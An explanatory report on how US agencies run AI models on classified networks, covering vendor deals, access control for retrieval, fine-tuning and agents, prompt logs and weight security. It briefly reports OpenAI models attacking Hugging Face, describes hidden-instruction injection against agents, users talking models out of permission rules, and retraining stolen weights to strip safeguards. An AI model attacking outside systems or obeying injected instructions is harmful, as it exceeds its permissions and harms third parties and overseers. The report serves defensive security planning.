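Updates follow the same route, whether they contain new weights, a fix to the software that runs the model or a better filter for forbidden requests. The company can install a fix on a public service within hours, but on a closed network someone has to import, test and approve it, and each network needs its own installation.

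### Claude Gov and the Venado supercomputer

Anthropic made its Claude Gov models for classified environments and limits access to people who work in them. Anthropic says these models refuse to work with classified material less often than its ordinary models do, and that they are better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages and dialects. Most outside researchers can't check these claims because they can't use the models.

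Claude was the first frontier model used in the Pentagon's classified work. It was deployed as part of Maven, a set of military software tools from Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore did not have to build its own classified service, but spreading Claude through another company's product made the model harder to remove.

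Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, under a deal announced on January 30, 2025. The model would be available to scientists at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described the model only as "o1 or another o-series model."

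That flexibility was useful because the laboratory first had to move Venado to a classified network, and the model was not running until late August, seven months after the deal. By then, the laboratory could install o3, which OpenAI had released in April. A contract for o1 alone would have left the scientists with a model almost nine months old. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the launch on August 28 and described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

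Venado was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, and few agencies have a comparable machine. Most would have to rent classified computing capacity from a cloud company, which has to maintain a separate data center for them.

### What the 2026 agreements cover

Breaking Defense reported in May 2026 that the eight companies' products were "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, and called IL7 a "semi-official" term. But a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were still completing their contracts, and the department did not say when any model would be available. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) said it was unclear whether all eight had full authorization. The agreements are therefore evidence that the companies had permission to proceed, but weak evidence that eight working systems existed that spring.

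By September, about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all of the work on Maven, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He told reporters that the rest would move by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending his own decision during a lawsuit, which is a reason for some caution about his account of what users prefer.

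Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. That mistake is more serious on closed networks, where an agency that loses its supplier can't switch to a competitor's public website while it waits for a replacement. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that having several models would also help users learn how their answers differ.

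### Who can watch a model on a closed network

When someone uses a public chatbot, the question is processed on servers run by the chatbot's company, which can look for signs of misuse across millions of accounts and study and correct failures. On a closed network, the questions and answers stay with the government. Uncleared engineers cannot read them, and even a crash report may need a review before it leaves the network.

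OpenAI says it can still watch for misuse. In its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it kept control of its "safety stack," the filters and other protections around the model, and said it would run and update classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI expects the classifiers and cleared staff to let it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It supplies the models only through a cloud, not on equipment in the field, and the deal excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA.

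If the agreement works as OpenAI describes, the company sees considerably more than a vendor that hands over a copy of its weights. But a classifier works mostly from the text of a conversation. If a user asks the model to summarize a list of phone calls, the classifier may not be able to determine whether the callers are Americans or whether a court has approved the search. Someone with a clearance and a need to know has to check, and the government decides who has both.

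Independent researchers found many of the known weaknesses of public models by trying thousands of odd requests. They can't do this with Claude Gov because they have no access to it. A cleared team can repeat published tests, but a small team will probably find fewer new problems than the public does.

### What isolation buys

A closed network stops most attackers because they can't connect to it. The hackers who forged Microsoft logins in 2023 could use them from abroad because the mail servers were on the internet. To open a mailbox on SIPRNet with the same forged login, they would first have had to get onto that network. Isolation also limits what a misbehaving AI agent can reach. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face needed a network route to it, which an agent on a properly isolated network doesn't have.

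Isolating a network doesn't protect it completely. In 2008, someone plugged a flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and malicious code on the drive spread to both unclassified and classified American networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the attack two years later. Isolation also didn't stop Edward Snowden or Jack Teixeira from leaking classified documents, because both already had access to the networks.

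Late patches make such a breach worse, because an intruder may find flaws that everyone else has already fixed. Administrators of an isolated system have some reason to delay patching, since outsiders can't easily reach it, but each delay leaves them more dependent on the isolation working. Mythos reportedly found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

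Separate networks also raise hardware costs. Nvidia's H200, a chip for running AI models, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a network needs at least eight of these chips to load it, even if only ten analysts use it. Running it on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks takes at least 24. An agency can't normally lend idle chips on the Secret network to a busy unclassified service, so it has to buy enough chips for each network's busiest hour. Each network also holds a complete copy of the weights, which someone has to guard.

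These burdens are easy to justify for records that could expose an intelligence source or a war plan. They are harder to justify for routine CUI, where the Pentagon's extra steps over civilian agencies must add enough protection to justify a wait of several months and a worse chatbot than staff have at home.

### How far behind the government runs

A few releases have dates precise enough to compare:

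| Model | Public release | Government release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026, for civilian agencies already using ChatGPT Enterprise | 1 day |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025, on Venado's classified network | 134 days |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 2, 2024, in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | 415 days |

Bloomberg reported the GPT-4 launch in May 2024. Microsoft had spent 18 months on the system. When it went live, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, so the lag was longer than the table shows. The model could read files that analysts gave it but could not learn from them.

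Three cases from different years can't establish how much delay each type of network causes. The longest delay was in the earliest case, when nobody had done this before, and the o3 figure includes time spent moving a supercomputer. But the difference between one day and several months is too large to dismiss, and it fits how the systems work, since only GPT-5.6 went into an existing service.

Government employees can't always use a model on the day it is released. Health and Human Services got GPT-5.6 in late July, two weeks or more after it became available to federal customers, according to Nextgov/FCW. Parts of the government can also learn about a model before the public does. OpenAI showed the models to selected partners in late June and discussed them with the government before the general release.

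A short lag also has a disadvantage, because it gives agencies less time to learn from other people's accidents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, took part in the attack on Hugging Face the same month that federal employees began using it. On July 23, when the model had been in the federal marketplace for almost two weeks, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said he did not want companies with such an approach to security "in the federal marketplace." An agency that waits a month or two can learn from such accidents, but it spends that time without the new model's help in finding its own flaws.

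### The White House and Claude Mythos

Civilian agencies were waiting mainly for permission to use Claude Mythos. On April 14, 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, federal chief information officer Gregory Barbaccia emailed technology and security chiefs at the Cabinet departments. He wrote that his office, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies," according to a Bloomberg story published in the Miami Herald as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. He told them to expect more information in the coming weeks but did not promise access or give a date.

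Three days later, an OMB spokesperson denied that any policy was changing, saying in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026) that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies." Barbaccia had described preparations, not a decision, so the two statements are compatible, but agencies could hardly use them to plan.

The NSA was already using the model even though its parent department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of April 19. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, did not have it. CISA had by then lost more than a third of its staff.

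By June, several agency technology chiefs were complaining that the White House's cyber office had told them almost nothing. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), one person described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, which had itself briefed the chiefs in early May. Another person thought the complaints were less uniform and called the model no "magical silver bullet," since an agency still has to confirm each flaw it finds and decide how to respond. Agencies do have to do that work, which is a reason to give the model first to those with enough staff to fix the flaws, but the distribution doesn't seem to have followed any such rule.

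CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around June 10 but still had no clear guidance on how to use it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

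An ordinary account doesn't establish its owner's citizenship, which helps explain why Anthropic did not try to remove only foreign users. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency also lost the model, though they may have kept earlier versions. Almost all NSA staff with clearances are citizens, so the nationality rule alone can't explain why they lost access. They may have been using the same commercial service as everyone else, or the dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain label may have contributed.

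On July 1, the Commerce Department was preparing to lift the controls. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that both models would return. Days later, about three months after Barbaccia's email, Reuters' sources said CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit.

In September, Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, said Mythos would become available "on the high side," which usually means on classified networks. That would not help most civilian technology chiefs, whose networks are unclassified.

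## Permissions inside an AI system, for people and for AI agents

A Secret network keeps out people without a Secret clearance, but it can't check whether an analyst already on it needs a particular report. The software that holds the reports has to do that. This is fairly simple when she asks to open one file, but harder when she asks a language model a question, because the model may read fifty files and combine them in a single answer.

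### Roles and attributes

Most office software grants permissions by role, so all benefits examiners get the same ones. On USAi, agencies use a console to control who can use which models, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025).

Roles can also limit what people see inside a database. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models respect such limits, using four roles for each of 233 databases. The most senior role could read everything. A second could read only certain tables, and a third could read every table but not every column, a restriction an office might use to hide names or financial details. The lowest could read only a few harmless tables and some totals.

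Roles tend to multiply. An agency that wants separate permissions for examiners, trainees and supervisors in each of 50 states must maintain 150 roles. Attribute-based access control replaces them with a rule about the user, the file and the situation. For example, an examiner may open a case if it comes from her state, nobody has sealed it, and she is on an agency computer. The rule depends on accurate data, so if the personnel system still lists her old state, she can open the wrong cases.

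The office that owns an ordinary file can usually share it with anyone, but the label on classified information applies to everyone, and the person holding a document can't waive it.

### Levels and compartments

The standard rule for such labels dates from the early 1970s, when the military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. In *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the research organization MITRE, Bell and LaPadula (1973) modeled the problem mathematically. In their model, a compromise occurs if anyone gets information without the right clearance or without a need to know. They represented need to know with categories, which work like compartments, attached to each user and file.

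In the form that engineers now use, a user may read an item only if

level(user) ≥ level(item) and compartments(item) ⊆ compartments(user)

The symbol ⊆ means that every compartment on the item's label is also on the user's list. Both conditions have to hold, so a general with a Top Secret clearance and no compartments can't read a Secret report in compartment A.

Suppose that a model reads two documents to answer a question. One is Secret and in compartment A, and the other is Confidential and in compartment B. The answer takes the higher level and all the compartments:

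level = max(Secret, Confidential) = Secret

compartments = {A} ∪ {B} = {A, B}

A reader cleared for Secret and compartment A has a high enough clearance level but lacks a required compartment, so he may not see the answer. He is allowed to read the Secret document by itself, so the system can run the model again with only that document and give him an answer he may read.

Human authors follow a similar rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires anyone who writes a document from classified sources to mark it with the highest classification level of the information it includes. Paraphrasing the information doesn't lower its level. In an example from ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020), an employee who paraphrases Secret charts for a slide presentation can't make the slides on an unclassified computer.

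A careful system labels a model's answer according to every document the model read, including those it doesn't seem to have used, because nobody can reliably determine which documents influenced a given sentence. The model can list its sources, but that list is also generated text and may be wrong. A human author, by contrast, usually knows which sources she used and can leave out the Secret ones.

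This can leave labels higher than the content requires. If an analyst shows a chatbot one Top Secret report in the morning and later asks about a train timetable in the same conversation, the answer about the timetable is labeled Top Secret. Starting a new conversation for each subject prevents most of these cases. For the rest, the agency needs a person with the authority to review an answer and lower its label.

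The calculated label can also be too low. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. A model that combines thousands of harmless shipping records may well produce such a compilation, and no formula based on the records' labels would detect it.

Later versions of Bell and LaPadula's model also restrict writing. A program that has read Secret material may not write to a Confidential file, because it could copy the material into a file that someone without a Secret clearance could read.

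### Filtering before the model reads

Many government chatbots answer from an agency's own documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection for passages related to the question and gives them to the model along with it. With permissions, the steps are:

1. The system looks up the user's level, compartments and roles.
2. It excludes every passage that she may not read.
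3. It searches the remaining passages for the most relevant ones.
4. The model reads those passages and writes an answer.
5. The system labels the answer according to the passages.

The system has to exclude restricted material before the model reads anything, because a filter on the finished answer can miss secrets, just as the guards between networks can. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, demonstrated this problem with an email assistant. The assistant could put a confidential figure in a draft in a form that got past a filter and looked harmless even to the user who approved the message.

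Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, conclude that the system should check the permissions of everyone involved. If an analyst wants a draft reply to a colleague with a copy to a contractor, the system may retrieve only what all three may read. The researchers allow an exception if the user reviews the draft and explicitly agrees to share something the recipients couldn't otherwise read. This exception works for ordinary office files, but an analyst can't consent to give a classified document to someone who isn't cleared for it.

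A filter enforces whatever permissions exist, including mistaken ones. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about Microsoft Copilot customers who found that the assistant could let them read personnel documents and their chief executive's email. Many offices have folders that everyone can open but nobody knows about. An AI assistant can find them in seconds, so an agency should correct its old permissions before it connects an assistant.

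An AI model could filter documents by judging from their content who should see them. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that adds AI filters of this kind to ordinary role checks. In a test with invented roles, the system made the right access decision 85 percent of the time. A program that compares labels, by contrast, makes a mistake only when a label or a user's record is wrong. AI may be more useful for finding documents whose labels look wrong, so that a person can correct the labels before anyone searches the collection.

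### A model trained on restricted data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection, such as an agency's past reports. The model then needs less background with each question, but nobody can filter the training documents for each user, because their content is blended into the model's weights. Defense Department data has reportedly been used for fine-tuning already (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*).

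The safe rule, as Bhatt and colleagues state it, is that a user may access a model only if she may read every document in its training data. A single Top Secret file among 100,000 Secret ones therefore makes the whole model Top Secret.

Researchers have repeatedly extracted training text from models word for word, even though models don't memorize most of it. A model can also reveal a policy by paraphrasing it. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training, limits what a model can learn from any single document. It gives much less protection to a secret that appears in 500 related documents, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that enough noise to hide the whole group would ruin the model.

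An agency therefore has to choose between a model for many people and a model that knows a lot. Suppose that an office of 100 people has these options:

| Who gets the model | Documents that all of them may read | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 staff | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 investigators | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 senior investigators | 20,000 | 60,000 |

Bhatt and colleagues suggest maximizing the product in the last column, which favors the model for everyone. Finding the best combination in a large organization can take too long to be practical, so they use a shortcut. For each existing access list, they find all the documents that everyone on it may read, then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

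The product treats every document as equally useful, which is a weakness. If the 2,000 documents that all 100 people may read are mostly parking rules and holiday schedules, the model for 30 investigators might be the only one worth training. Bhatt and colleagues mention giving important documents more weight as a possible improvement.

Permissions also change after training. If an investigator loses access to one of the 5,000 documents, the agency has to revoke her access to the model too, or retrain it without that document. With retrieval, the system can stop showing her passages from that document. Retrieval is much easier to manage than fine-tuning for information whose access list changes often.

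### Thirty-two combinations

A person may belong to any combination of the compartments on a network, including none. With five compartments, that makes

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations

Each combination of compartments could need its own fine-tuned model. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations, and a second clearance level doubles that number. An agency needs models only for the combinations its staff actually hold, which may be far fewer. It can also give someone cleared for compartments A, B and C the model for A and B, though that model would lack the knowledge from C.

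*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposed separating models by role and clearance level. This takes fewer resources with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train one adapter for each access policy. One adapter might reveal everything it learned and another might mask personal details, and a request needs the right digital token to unlock the sensitive knowledge.

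An agency could also train one adapter per compartment and switch on several at once, so that five adapters would serve all 32 combinations. But adapters trained separately don't always work well together. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that performance generally fell when they switched on more than one adapter.

Roland and colleagues developed an alternative called GRAM, which adds a small module to a model's layers for each restricted subject and trains the model and modules together. A batch of text about viruses always updates the virology module and never the other subjects' modules. The operator can then remove a module to deny a user that subject. Their main test used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Keeping or removing each of these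 four modules gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, and a fifth module would give 32.

Each version's score measures how much ordinary training would produce the same performance. A score of 1 matches a model trained on all the data, and 0.6 matches that model 60 percent of the way through its training. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the extra topics it was supposed to keep. Models trained separately for each combination scored 0.96 but needed five times as much computing in total. On the real subjects, the two approaches also performed about equally.

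GRAM did better than separate training when many labels were missing, as is likely in old government archives. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack (lower is better), while the separately trained models scored 0.85 because they had still learned virology from unlabeled text.

GRAM is less suitable for classified compartments than these results suggest. In the main test, text about a restricted subject also updated the shared part of the model in half of the batches, so removing a module doesn't remove everything the model learned from that compartment's documents. This may be acceptable if the aim is to make a model bad at virology, but under Bell and LaPadula's rule the shared part would inherit every compartment's restrictions. An adapter avoids this problem if the underlying model was never trained on restricted data. Roland and colleagues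 also haven't tested GRAM above 5 billion weights, or on models that have had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

Giving one model everything and telling it who may know what would be much simpler. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well that works on about 16,000 hospital documents. It defines four jobs, such as medical practitioner and financial accountant, with four permission levels each. The models received documents containing both permitted and forbidden details and had to reveal only the permitted ones.

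The table shows how often each model leaked forbidden information. It also gives the F1 score for answer quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if answers include wrong facts or leave out permitted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama: quality | Qwen2.5 7B: leaks | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 85.3 | 97.0% | 77.3 |
| Rules in the instructions | 9.0% | 83.2 | 42.2% | 53.8 |
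| PERMIT | 0.0% | 82.8 | 2.5% | 80.4 |

With rules in its instructions, Qwen leaked in 42 percent of cases and gave much worse answers to questions it should have answered. Llama followed the rules better, but its leak rate rose from 9 to 14 percent when users tried to talk it out of them, for instance by claiming a higher rank.

An ordinary permission check compares a user's record with a file's label, and nothing the user types can change either one. A language model processes an instruction to keep a secret as text, together with the secret and the user's question, and any of the three can affect the answer. The model will probably follow the instruction, but an agency that wants to be sure doesn't give the model the secret.

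PERMIT, the method in the last row, changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. Sun and colleagues compared the numbers inside the model with and without a statement of the user's permissions. Most of the difference lay along a few directions, with 13 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions accounting for 80 percent of it. They then trained a small adjustment along such directions for each permission level. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that steered models in a similar way without training, using a small set of examples for each permission.

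A leak rate of 2.5 percent is far better than 42 percent, but it would still mean 250 leaks in 10,000 similar questions. Bell and LaPadula insisted on "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy," but Sun and colleagues give no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to ordinary access control.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to write out a permission check before each answer: the permission the question requires, the permission the user has, and whether the two match. If they don't match, the model refuses to answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the change in accuracy for authorized users ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 10.3 across three models and five sets of questions and tasks. The largest loss was on an exam with 57 subjects, each with its own permission.

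Users with the wrong permission almost never got an answer to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, even when they used known tricks for getting around a model's rules. The smallest model was less reliable at refusing users who had no permission at all. It answered 6.5 percent of their plain requests, and up to 9.1 percent when they used a trick.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with separate models for each permission, and found that the separate models still answered many questions they should not have. This comparison understates how well separate models protect classified information. The questions came from public exams, so any model could answer some of them from general knowledge, but a separate model can't reveal the contents of a classified report it was never given.

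Klisura and colleagues' database tests are the most useful for an agency because their access rules resemble real ones. The models had to write a database query if the user's role allowed it and refuse otherwise. Having a separate model check each query usually improved the refusals. With GPT-4o mini, the F1 score for refusals rose from 80 to 88 on the easier set of databases. But every approach did worse with longer rules. On the harder set, the score with a checker fell from 90 with short rules to 69 with long ones.

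Klisura and colleagues graded the models against correct decisions produced by a simple program, which compares the tables and columns a query needs with the user's permissions. An agency could use such a program, instead of a model, to make the access decisions. The model would write the query, and the database would run it only if the user had permission.

All these experiments used small or older models, and the best current ones would probably leak less. But a security officer still couldn't guarantee how a model would respond to an untested question. The methods make sense as a second layer, for example to keep home addresses out of answers for staff who may read the whole file but don't need that detail.

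### Whose permissions an agent has

Besides answering questions, an AI agent can open files, query databases and send messages, so it needs either its own permissions or someone else's. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models now have authorized access to classified networks, and that agents built on GenAI.mil may work with some of the Defense Department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Return to the supply clerk at a Marine Corps base, and suppose that her office has an agent for checking suppliers, with its own service account. These are invented permissions for the two of them:

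| Information | Clerk | Agent's service account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair contracts at her base | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair contracts at other bases | No | Yes | No |
| Fraud investigations of suppliers | No | Yes | No |
| The clerk's email | Yes | No | No |

If the agent runs under its service account, it can use everything in the third column for anyone who asks. The clerk asks which of three companies should repair a generator. The agent finds an open fraud investigation of one of them and advises her to avoid that company. She had no right to know about the investigation and didn't try to find out. If she mentions it to the company's salesman, the suspects can start destroying evidence.

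Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. Li and colleagues point out that an AI agent can also act on a stranger's request if it reads a web page or document containing hidden instructions.

The agent could instead run under the clerk's permissions. It then couldn't show her the investigation, but it could read her email and send messages from her account, which has nothing to do with checking suppliers. A mistake or a hidden instruction could do as much damage as the clerk could. The records would also show only her name, so nobody could tell later whether she or the agent had sent a message.

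The safest choice is usually to let the agent do something only if both it and the clerk have permission. This limits the agent to the repair contracts at her base, which are what the task requires. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the second agent may do only what all three have permission to do.

The overlap sometimes blocks legitimate work. The clerk might need the average price of a repair across all bases, but she isn't allowed to read the other bases' contracts. The contracts office can solve this by giving her permission to use a small program that returns only the average. The program should not return an average of only one or two contracts, because she could work out individual prices from it.

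An agent that updates a database every night has no user, so it has to run under a service account. The agency should give the account only the permissions it needs for that job and name an employee who is responsible for it.

Even with the overlap, the agent could read a contract that the clerk may see and save a summary in a folder that the whole base can open. The rule against writing to a lower level also applies here. Bell and LaPadula's 1973 model treated programs as stand-ins for their users, so it needs little change to cover an agent. The system must label whatever the agent writes and check the label against who can read the destination. It can also require the clerk's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message outside the agency.

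### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has started to work out how agencies and companies should do this. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to build and document working examples. The paper consists mostly of questions. One is how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Another is how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result.

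The paper discusses using OAuth for agents that act on a user's behalf. In this existing standard, a program carries a token that specifies what the program may do. The clerk's agent could carry a token that identifies both her and the agent, lets the agent read repair contracts at one base, and expires after ten minutes. The paper also suggests using SCIM, which already handles employees' accounts, to create and revoke agents' identities. This would help on GenAI.mil when people who have built agents leave.

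The proposed project covers agents inside an organization but not agents from untrusted sources. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, although an agency can leak compartmented information through them just as easily. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for November 10 on the feedback and NIST's next steps. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, but agencies deploying agents now have to make many of these decisions without it.

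### What a prompt log shows

A useful log records who asked, when and through which agent, along with the full text of the question and answer. It also records the documents the system retrieved, the permission checks it made and any actions the agent took. The question alone is often useless to an investigator, since "summarize these" could refer to trivial or highly sensitive documents.

Suppose a detail from a Secret report appears in a newspaper. An investigator can search the log for that report and list everyone who received an answer based on it. If 3,000 people could have read the report and the system used it in answers for 12, she can start with those 12, though she also has to check who opened the file directly. She can also look for questions unrelated to a person's job. Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed him reading intelligence unrelated to his, and a log would record such activity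 even if coworkers hesitated to report it.

The log can't show why someone asked a question or prove who was at the keyboard. It is much less useful if an agent runs under a service account, because every request may appear under the same name. Booth and colleagues therefore want to link each action to both the agent and the person who authorized it, and to track where the agent's instructions came from. They also ask how to prevent tampering with the records, which would matter most if the suspect is an administrator.

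The government already monitors what users do on its classified networks, but a prompt log also contains copies of the classified information itself. Like a model's answers, the log takes the highest classification level and all the compartments of its entries. On a network with five compartments, only someone admitted to all five may read the complete log. Few investigators qualify, and those who do become very attractive targets for foreign intelligence services. The log may also contain an employee's questions about her divorce or about how to report her boss.

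An agency can reduce the risk by storing each log entry under its own label, so that an investigator cleared for compartment A can read the entries for A. It can also store the times, names and document numbers apart from the full text, and require two people to approve opening the text. Deleting old entries limits what a thief can take, but it can destroy evidence. Teixeira leaked documents for months before the FBI arrested him, so a log that kept entries for only 90 days would have lost the earliest evidence.

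## Guarding the model weights

Account rules, document filters and prompt logs don't affect someone who runs a stolen copy of the weights on his own machines.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the model's cost. According to a study by the research organization RAND (2024), the computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

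*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, with little money or effort. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model for a new task. Legal terms are hard to enforce. Meta's license for its published models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. These examples involve weights that companies released on purpose, but a thief can do the same with stolen ones.

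The size of the weights helps the defender. Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so a thief has to move a very large file. An engineer can, however, remember a model's architecture, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a brief conversation can give away a valuable training technique.

### Whose weights they are

An agency that trains its own model owns the weights and decides who may handle them. It may also have to share them with other agencies, and every recipient then has a copy to guard.

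Responsibility is harder to divide when a company's model runs on government hardware, as OpenAI's o3 does on the Venado supercomputer. The company owns the weights, but the agency controls the building, the network and most of the staff. If the weights are encrypted, the contract should specify who holds the key. A company that holds it can stop the model from running by refusing to supply the key, which an agency may not accept for a system it depends on. If the agency holds the key, the company has to trust the agency's administrators not to make an extra copy.

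A third possibility is that an agency downloads a published model and trains it further on its own records. Guarding copies of the published model is pointless, as RAND notes, because anyone can download another. Only the adaptation is secret, and it can be very small. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, describe a common type of adapter called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For each large table of weights, W, it learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W:

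adapted weights = W + BA

Suppose the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adaptation matrices B and A each have a short side of 16. W then contains 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or about 0.8 percent as many. An agency can easily lock up a file that small, but a thief can also move it quickly. Merging the adaptation into the full model doesn't hide it, because anyone with the merged file can subtract the published weights to recover it.

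### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. It based them largely on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs for sensitive files |
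| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys for sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | Hardware limits on output; protection of weights while in use; four independent layers of security |
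| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. Strong protection against one does little against the others, so encrypted weights can still be stolen if someone has left an unencrypted copy on a test server.

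The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should be authorized to access the weights, a limit others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

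### Inside the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft of March 2026 tries to specify that level in enough detail to build it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for AI companies to follow voluntarily. They hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and start with the things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

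The draft puts all development and use of the protected models on a network with no outside connections. The network can link offices in different cities, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two," under which a flaw in one product should not expose the data.

That network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. They hold the weights and only the machines that need to read them, for example to train the model or answer questions with it. Each enclave must be in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Large transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks or other physical media.

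An enclave runs only code that someone has tested, approved and digitally signed. The chips reject any code without a valid signature. Programmers can't write and try out code inside the enclave. AI models that write their own experiments must run them elsewhere on the network, in confined machines with few privileges.

Data from outside first goes to a separate staging area, where software scans it for poisoned training data and text designed to manipulate a model. People review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, and they list better detection among the main unsolved problems.

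The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs rooms for compartmented intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and people enter through a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored.

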